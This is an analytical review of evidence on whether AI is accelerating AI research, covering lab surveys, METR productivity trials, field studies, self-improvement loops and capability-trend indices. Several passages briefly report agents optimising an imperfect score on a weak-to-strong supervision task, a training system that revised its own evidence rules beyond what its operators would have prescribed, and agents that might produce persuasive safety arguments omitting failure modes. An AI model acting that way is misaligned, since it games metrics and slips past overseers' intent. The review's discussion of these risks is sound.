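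The most important assumption is that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. Without this assumption, a large volume of code does not show that the code was valuable. People may write more code because it has become fun or because their employer encourages it. Kwa describes colleagues at METR who generate things they would never write by hand, such as a visualiser for a project's tasks or a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check.

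Other corrections raise the estimate. If AI makes the rest of the job only 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone. An uplift of around two is easier to defend, given the doubts about the length of the code and the many people in Anthropic's average who don't do research. Either figure would mean AI helps Anthropic's researchers a great deal, and on Greenblatt's weights would raise the pace of AI progress by less than 50%.

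### Tasks with a score

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Because the task stays the same, the results are strong evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work. But the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already removed most of the easily fixed inefficiencies from the code that trains Claude.

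In a more ambitious experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor alone, and 100% matched the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This case fits Salvaggio's argument that a loop can be no better than its signal of success, since the agents were very good at raising a score that turned out to be an imperfect guide to what Anthropic wanted.

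Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic looked for moments in its researchers' work with Claude where the researcher had made a mistake. It showed various models the session up to that point and had a separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judge whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. All 129 moments in the sample were human mistakes, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The useful part of the result is the improvement between models, which is much smaller than the improvement on the coding task.

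### Research that AI "leads"

Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, a personal newsletter about the pace of AI, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated with a researcher on more than 90% of the tasks. About 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on the company's main internal platform.

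This index comes closer than any other company figure to measuring how far AI has moved from helping with research to directing it. But humans supervise Claude when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, according to its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. A model may misjudge who had the important idea in a long exchange, and a new version of the rating model could change the index even if the research stayed the same.

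The share can also rise while people lead exactly as much research as before. If a team leads 100 projects and agents become cheap, it might also have Claude lead 35 small projects that nobody would otherwise have started. If each project counts equally, Claude now leads 26% of the work, although it has not taken over any of the original 100. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still too large to ignore, but judging its effect on progress would require knowing how much the projects Claude led were worth.

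In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can handle well-defined research tasks under human direction. The newsletter reports that by August OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human employee. This figure measures how long agents ran, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to it as one that finds something. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had still needed a person to intervene.

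Google's leaders have talked about the pace of development. In October 2026, according to the newsletter, co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already making training and releases faster and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months. This is a stronger claim than a count of code, but outsiders cannot tell from a remark on an earnings call how much of the acceleration is due to AI and how much to more chips and staff.

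### What staff think

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, the company wrote that it took the figure seriously and that it matched its own experience. By June the company expected the true increase to be somewhat lower, and thought that many respondents might not have considered the question carefully.

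Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the answer was literally true. He argued that a fourfold uplift, read plainly, means Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff had no AI but each got four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. If he believed this, he would cut his median estimate of the time until AI fully automates coding from four years to about 1.3. He guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering work alone. He believed that the estimates of Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail were closer to 1.5 than to 4.

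He had no internal data, so his 1.55 is an informed guess. His distinction between kinds of uplift is more useful. Suppose that someone's work last week took her 40 hours with AI and would have taken 160 without it. She can honestly report a fourfold gain. But without AI she would have done only the most valuable 40 hours of that work, and the rest may have added only half as much value again, which makes her uplift in value 1.5. Anthropic tries to prevent this overestimate by asking about projects that people would have worked on regardless, but those projects still include plenty of optional work. In one of the company's examples, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic had not been willing to spend that much of an engineer's time on the fixes, so they were presumably worth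 less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its own survey in May, defining value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". When a company asks only one question about output, each respondent has to decide whether to report speed or value.

METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a different staff survey that month. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, because the survey was small and poorly framed, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that the company had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially well before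 it could do all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion, because evidence since the model's release, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. The February survey had made Anthropic too sure that little was happening, whereas the March survey produced a figure that was probably too high.

### How much uplift would double the pace

Anthropic's official position on speed was much more cautious than its productivity figures. The April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview put AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress at "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". The acceleration was mostly in engineering, with less in research judgement. Kwa sees no contradiction with his own estimate, because a researcher's uplift differs from the pace of the whole company.

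Anthropic also estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times what it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed uplift was fourfold. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate. Under his weights, a fourfold uplift gives 1.75 times the pace, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 5.3. He believed the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8. He also considered weights of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would require uplifts of about 21 and 3.7 respectively. The highest of these figures is about half of Anthropic's.

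Later evidence favours the lower estimates. The assessment METR published in November found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In it, staff put their own uplift at about 12, and those answers were probably inflated too. Unless something other than AI caused most of the doubling, the threshold the company set in April was far too high, and a reader who relied on its statement would have expected the doubling much later.

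Anthropic's figures can't support another claim in its June essay, that a conservative reading of the evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good judgement about which research to do. The company argued that each person can direct far more work, but going from two projects per researcher to ten is a single gain, and compounding would need a series of them. Anthropic reports in the same essay that human code review had become a new bottleneck and that its staff now had far more ideas than the company could pursue.

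### OpenAI's "High" rating for self-improvement

OpenAI rates its models for several kinds of dangerous capability, including AI self-improvement. It reported that none of its earlier GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level in this category. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra is the first model rated "High" in self-improvement that the company has released to the public, while Sol falls below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported.

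OpenAI's tests of "self-improvement" cover particular jobs in AI research, although the term suggests a model that makes itself better. Mowshowitz lists five in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, write faster low-level code for an OpenAI chip, cut the time it takes to train a small language model, improve an existing model with further training on a fixed budget, and build prediction models from competition data. People specify every task and decide what counts as success, so the rating is about AI as a capable research assistant. It does not mean that Astra can plan and build its successor, and it does not measure how fast OpenAI's models improve.

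On the test with the small language model, Astra cut training time by an average of 43% and Sol by 15%, according to the newsletter. A cut of 43% makes training about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic's 52-times speedup with Mythos Preview came from a similar kind of task, but the starting code was different, and so was the room for improvement. The two figures therefore don't show that Mythos Preview is thirty times better at research than Astra.

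Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that the model had reached the level. He doubted that the tests alone give a full picture, but thought they were good enough when combined with the company's experience using the model. OpenAI also scored Astra and Sol on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap between them was very small, and with so few data points Mowshowitz could not tell whether the new models were above the existing trend or on it.

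## Experiments and field studies of AI doing research and software work

When Anthropic asked its staff how much more they got done with AI, employees had to guess how much they would have done without it. In a randomised trial, researchers can measure this instead, because they randomly assign which tasks people do with AI and which they do without it.

### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports the best-known trial of this kind, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran for METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor, a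 code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, writing longer code could not count as getting more done.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though the tasks they expected to be long tended to be long.

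Screen recordings and interviews suggested some reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The projects averaged over a million lines, and the developers knew a lot about them that the AI didn't use. Becker and colleagues thought that AI might well speed people up on small new projects or in code they didn't know.

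The slowdown in this trial was measured with models that are long out of date. The developers' mistake is still relevant, because much of the evidence on uplift comes from self-reports. They overestimated AI's benefit by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the results of Anthropic's surveys by 1.5 would not correct them, because the tools, people and questions were different. But experienced developers who had used AI for many hours were still wrong about whether it sped them up at all.

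### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported how much AI changed the time per task:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the original group, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
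| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time. AI probably helped in the second trial, but both intervals include zero. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

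These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the others, so her total falls from 100 hours to 60. But if she submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial measures no speedup.

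METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants worked on something else while their agents ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

METR thought it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest recent models "cause material acceleration". This conclusion rests partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Their refusals to work without AI are better evidence, since they were turning down paid work. But they may have refused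 because working by hand had become tedious, even if it was not much slower. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR has been looking for a better study design. It could assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would make it harder for developers to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people would volunteer. Or it could give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would be less like their real work.

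### A company that set out to double its output

Field studies avoid the problem of refusals by following people who use AI in their normal work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 of the company's developers, covering January 2024 to April 2026.

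By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests to 36 while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.8 ÷ 1.2, or 1.5.

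The main estimate was that AI increased the number of pull requests 1.46-fold. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest came as they used it more. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate the effect because they attribute the company's rapid rise in pull requests in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. AI very likely raised the number of pull requests, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

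The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, so the developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. These figures don't measure the value of the code. The gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which may help explain why METR's first group, working on old projects, got so little help.

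The later gains were expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. The company did not limit its staff's use of AI tools and had many new repositories, so He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

### Gains shrink between code and finished product

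The number of pull requests at this company rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, wouldn't show up in this measure.

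Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured software releases and downloads as well as coding activity. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article on their research, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If each release still contained as much code as before, less than half of the code written at the highest rate of activity would reach users. Releases may now contain more code, in which case counting them understates the gain. The usual gap may also be smaller, since 180% is the largest increase they found. But without a matching rise in downloads, there is little sign that users wanted most of the extra output.

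*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a similar pattern in data on 22,000 developers collected by the software company Faros AI. Individual developers were still getting more done in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such a trace. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how people treat AI-written code.

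An AI company might lose less of the gain than an ordinary software company, because its researchers write a lot of code only to run their own experiments, and this code doesn't have to attract customers. They still need chips to run it and time to work out what the results mean.

None of these studies can measure the pace of a whole AI laboratory, which also depends on its compute and the tasks its staff choose. Outsiders also get new models later than the companies that make them. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers were already working with Mythos Preview, while the newest Claude model He and colleagues list for their study was Opus 4.6. A laboratory could run its own trial by giving some teams a new model a month before the others. Even this trial would miss part of the effect, because teams share their discoveries and compete for the same chips.

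### Agents on open research questions

In the coding studies, people still decided what to work on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do more of the research. They gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers from them in training or looked them up. Kirgis and colleagues then asked the researchers who wrote each paper to grade the results.

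The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. They made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on one approach may undervalue a different one. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since. But the result is an example of the bottleneck Lambert described, in which AI did all the engineering and the research still made little progress.

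Agents do much better when they have a score to raise. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested agents on ten language model failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deceiving users. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve the scores while keeping the model's general abilities largely intact. Their best methods greatly reduced the failures and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers. Starting with the humans' ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

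The comparison favored the agents, because each person had at most eight hours for a single attempt at a method, while the agents were judged by their best method. Even if people and agents were equally good on average, the best of many attempts would usually beat a single one. Still, the agents' methods worked on a benchmark they had not trained for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is a better result than in Anthropic's earlier experiment on weak supervisors, where the winning method did not transfer cleanly to the company's commercial models.

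It is doubtful that this success would extend to the rest of alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the field consists of fuzzy tasks whose results are hard for people to check. For example, an agent might write a convincing argument that a new model is safe but omit a way it could fail. If people and other agents tend to miss the same kind of error, adding more agents won't fix the problem, even if none is trying to deceive anyone. Such errors would also make research look faster than it was, because finding and correcting them would take more time later.

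### Small loops that run without people

Some experiments let an AI system repeat a small self-improvement loop. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes one at the Chinese company MiniMax, in which the M2.7 model worked on a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. Over 100 rounds without human help, M2.7 analysed failures, changed the scaffold's code and tested the changes. Performance on the company's own tests rose by 30%. In the company's ordinary model development, people still plan the experiments, and M2.7 does 30% to 50% of the daily work of running and adjusting them.

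*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, which further trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The system directed four rounds itself and finished within one point of the best human submission on its benchmark. It also revised its own rules about what counted as evidence, in ways its operators would not have prescribed. But it used only one starting model and one benchmark, and people had checked the set of options it could search. Its developers don't claim that recursive self-improvement is solved or nearly solved.

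Loops like these can stall when their feedback stops being useful. If a model fails 20 of 100 questions for five different reasons, a score of 80 doesn't show which problem to fix. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a training loop that responds to a plateau by changing how it examines the model. This may reveal a weakness the old tests missed, but it won't help if the model has reached its limit.

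Repeated improvement is evidence of compounding only if the system also gets better at making improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sets out how to show this. If a system changes how it chooses training data and its next model gains more than the last one did, the new method may be better, or the system may have had more compute or a better model to start from. To find out, researchers would have to run the old and new methods from the same starting point with the same resources and compare the improvements.

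*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) compared revising a program with writing a new one. Coding agents wrote programs for a simulated robot and revised them over several rounds. As a control, an agent also wrote a new program from scratch in each round. The revised program beat the new one in 26 of 34 rounds on test layouts hidden from the agents. But the best revision from each run beat the best new program in only five of eight runs, and lost in the other three. In a follow-up on one task, most of the advantage per round came from keeping the previous program, and little came from detailed feedback on its performance. Revision was more reliable than starting again because it preserved earlier gains. The same kind of agent did the revising throughout, so the experiment gives no evidence that the agent got better at revising.

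In September 2026, Duan, Liu and colleagues posted a preprint, *The last AI built by humans*, that proposes five levels of self-improvement. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead most of the development at the lower levels, and systems at the higher levels are increasingly able to identify their own weaknesses. The scale could make claims about autonomy more precise, but it doesn't measure how fast AI develops.

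Live Science also reports an objection from Bentley, a sceptic, that using feedback to improve AI systems is decades old. He is right about the history. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a design and keep the ones that score better. The term "self-improvement" is also broad. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) applies it to everything from a model that revises its own answer to AI that conducts AI research.

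In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun also says that the practice isn't new. He thinks attempts to have AI train new systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. He points to Anthropic's charts of AI's growing share of the research. However, agents could take over most of the engineering without making a creative leap.

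Bentley's objection is a good reason not to treat every feedback loop as the start of an intelligence explosion. It is a weaker argument against the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, because an old method can have much larger effects when the system using it can write code, run experiments and read the results.

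## Public measures of the rate of progress

Trials and field studies measure what people and agents get done with AI. To see whether the models themselves are improving faster, researchers plot each new model's score against its release date and look for a bend in the line. The main public series bend once, in 2024, and show no clear second bend by September 2026, although a recent doubling of the pace could easily have gone undetected.

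### What a straight line means

Suppose a model can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every six months, to two hours, then four, then eight. This growth appears as a steepening curve on an ordinary chart, but as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where every doubling takes up the same height. Each gain in hours is bigger than the last, but the doubling time stays the same, just as savings at a fixed 5% earn more each year without the interest rate going up.

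If AI progress were speeding itself up, the doubling time would keep shrinking, perhaps from six months to five and then four, and the line on a logarithmic chart would keep bending upwards. A single bend followed by a new straight line means that the pace rose once. AI could be contributing even if the line never bends, because its help may only be making up for new ideas getting harder to find.

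The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) behaves roughly like a logarithmic scale. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, a steady gain of 14 points a year corresponds to about 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

### The Epoch index up to September 2026

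OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150, in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch has published a score of 167 for Astra, but its *AI software progress* page gives 166. A gain of 17 points over those 13 months is about 16 points a year, and a gain of 16 is about 15 a year, so rounding alone changes the estimated rate by about a point a year.

Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. The line rises by 14 points a year and, extended to Astra's release date, predicts a score of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored close to the prediction, which was a fair test because Epoch fitted the line before Astra came out.

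But the interval is wide. If the pace had doubled on 9 June 2026, the frontier would have been only about three points above the line when Astra appeared, well inside the interval, and would not have left it until about mid-November.

The only later figure is a frontier score of 174 from Globaia, a website that charts AI trends with Epoch's data. Epoch's line reaches about 168 in mid-November, so 174 would be near the top of the interval and would be the first public sign of a faster pace. However, Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, but Epoch's September table gives it 126. The two sets of numbers may come from different versions of the index, so the gap between 166 and 174 is a poor measure of progress since September.

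Versions of the index differ because Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from the pattern of results, so new results can change old scores. In an earlier edition of the data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a point has no natural size, so nobody can check directly that the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 140 to 150.

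### Why the line steepened in 2024

Epoch AI had already found that the frontier score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found a smaller speedup, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding on four measures: the ECI, time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later scores, mainly those of the next six months. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, as in the simplest equation for an intelligence explosion.

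On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some of the steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the result is evidence for a one-off change of pace but doesn't rule out compounding. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

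New training methods explain this pattern better than AI-run research does. Around the time of the change, companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models compute for longer before answering. The method works best where a program can check the answer, and Epoch found the acceleration in programming and mathematics. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike most of this training. (Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a bend there.)

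AI-run research also came too late to be the main cause. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025, and the experienced developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly when they used the AI tools available in spring 2025.

The dates do not fit perfectly, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the bend that Epoch first found. But the record had hardly moved in the year before the bend. Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had in March 2023. Part of the bend in April may just reflect the long gap before a model clearly improved on GPT-4.

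### METR's time horizons

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* discusses METR's January 2026 update, in which the doubling time falls to about four months for a line through recent models and about three for a line through only the newest ones. The choice of starting point greatly affects any extrapolation. The table starts from the roughly five-hour horizon that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

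| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 54 hours, or over a week of work |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 320 hours, or about two months of work |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 1,280 hours, or about eight months of work |

Starting the trend line later reveals a recent change of pace sooner, but leaves fewer models to fit, so one lucky result can change its slope.

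The post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and expects the speedup to be temporary. A company that raises the share of its training compute spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% has increased that share fiftyfold, and it can't repeat such an increase without buying far more chips. By this reasoning, progress should return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027. The ECI showed no slowdown by September 2026, which is weak evidence against the prediction.

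The measured horizon also depends on the success rate required. Commenters on the post pointed out that in early 2026, horizons at 80% success looked much closer to a straight line than those at 50%, and that some METR staff suspected noise in the higher figures. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%.

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimates a model's 50% horizon by fitting a curve of success against task length and finding the length at which success falls to one half. When a model passes nearly every task, it has too few failures to locate that point. The longest task takes a person about 30 hours, and Todd's rough estimate of the horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 40 hours.

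Small technical choices can have large effects on the estimates. METR examined its modelling assumptions in March 2026, and a correction that month cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, equal to more than a month of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research updates, had no new time-horizon trend by 16 November. METR's series, once the clearest measure of the pace of progress, therefore can't show whether that pace changed in 2026.

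### Have discoveries sped up?

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) used a different kind of evidence, public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change of slope in these records around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and the two researchers audited the results but expected some mistakes to remain.

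Reports of security flaws rose sharply. The yearly rates below scale up the part of 2026 that the data cover.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 so far | Yearly rate, 2025 = 1 | Marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 | 1.3% |

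AI clearly accounts for much of the rise in the first two projects. At Microsoft, the people who found the flaws may not have mentioned using AI, or more people may have looked for flaws. The extra flaws may also matter less on average. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more published flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have used. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the second figure may still catch up.

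METR found that progress in mathematics has likely accelerated, though the acceleration is hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. This increase does not necessarily mean more mathematical progress. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that output per author had risen since late 2022, but that papers did not seem to contain more results, judging by their theorems, figures and tables.

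Lists of open problems are a better test because mathematicians wrote them before AI could help. Ben Green's list of 100 problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In the next eight months or so, mathematicians and AI systems resolved two more and half of a third. At the old rate, three or more solutions in that time would happen by chance about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of faster progress. Solutions to the much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős rose in 2026, with many credited to AI, but they had also risen in 2024, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

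METR found no clear acceleration in the algorithm records, which are the measure closest to recursive self-improvement. The seven series include the time needed to train a small language model (the nanoGPT speedrun), the strength of the chess program Stockfish, and the speed of Gurobi, commercial software for optimisation problems. AI had contributed five improvements to the nanoGPT record, a fairly small share of the total. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year.

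Only four of the seven series had enough recent activity to reveal a change in 2026, which weakens the negative result. Gurobi's data end in 2025, too early to show the change METR was looking for. The records for text compression and for the theoretical complexity of matrix multiplication last improved in 2023 and 2024.

METR still found the result puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible explanation is money, since companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws. Another is that AI laboratories have little reason to publish a cheaper way to train a model. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier models. Progress inside the companies could therefore be fast even if the public record is flat.

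AI can produce a burst of discoveries without improving any faster. If certain flaws take a certain level of skill to find, a steadily improving model finds none of them until it reaches that level, and then may find hundreds in a month.

### Todd and Naam on the curves of 2026

Todd wrote in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic might be driving the start of an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. His strongest evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, on which Mythos Preview appeared to make six months of progress in two. He found it most plausible that the jump was a fluke, a company catching up, or the result of an unusually large training run. He found it less plausible that the jump came from agentic skills that carry over to longer tasks, or from AI making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a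 much larger model, and his own estimate of how much AI sped up the researchers was too low to explain the jump.

Todd also looked at revenue, which is harder to game than a benchmark. By his figures, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year and 4.75-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd saw the same effect as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI.

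Chip rental prices were another possible sign. They normally fall by about 30% a year, but had risen by 30% in four months. Todd thought this might be a blip, or the start of the rise expected if software were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips.

At the time, Mythos seemed to be ahead of trend on Anthropic's index and on trend on Epoch's. In a comment below Todd's article, a reader pointed out that both results came from the same data. Naam had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with other companies' models. Anthropic had sped up relative to its own past, while the frontier across all companies had not.

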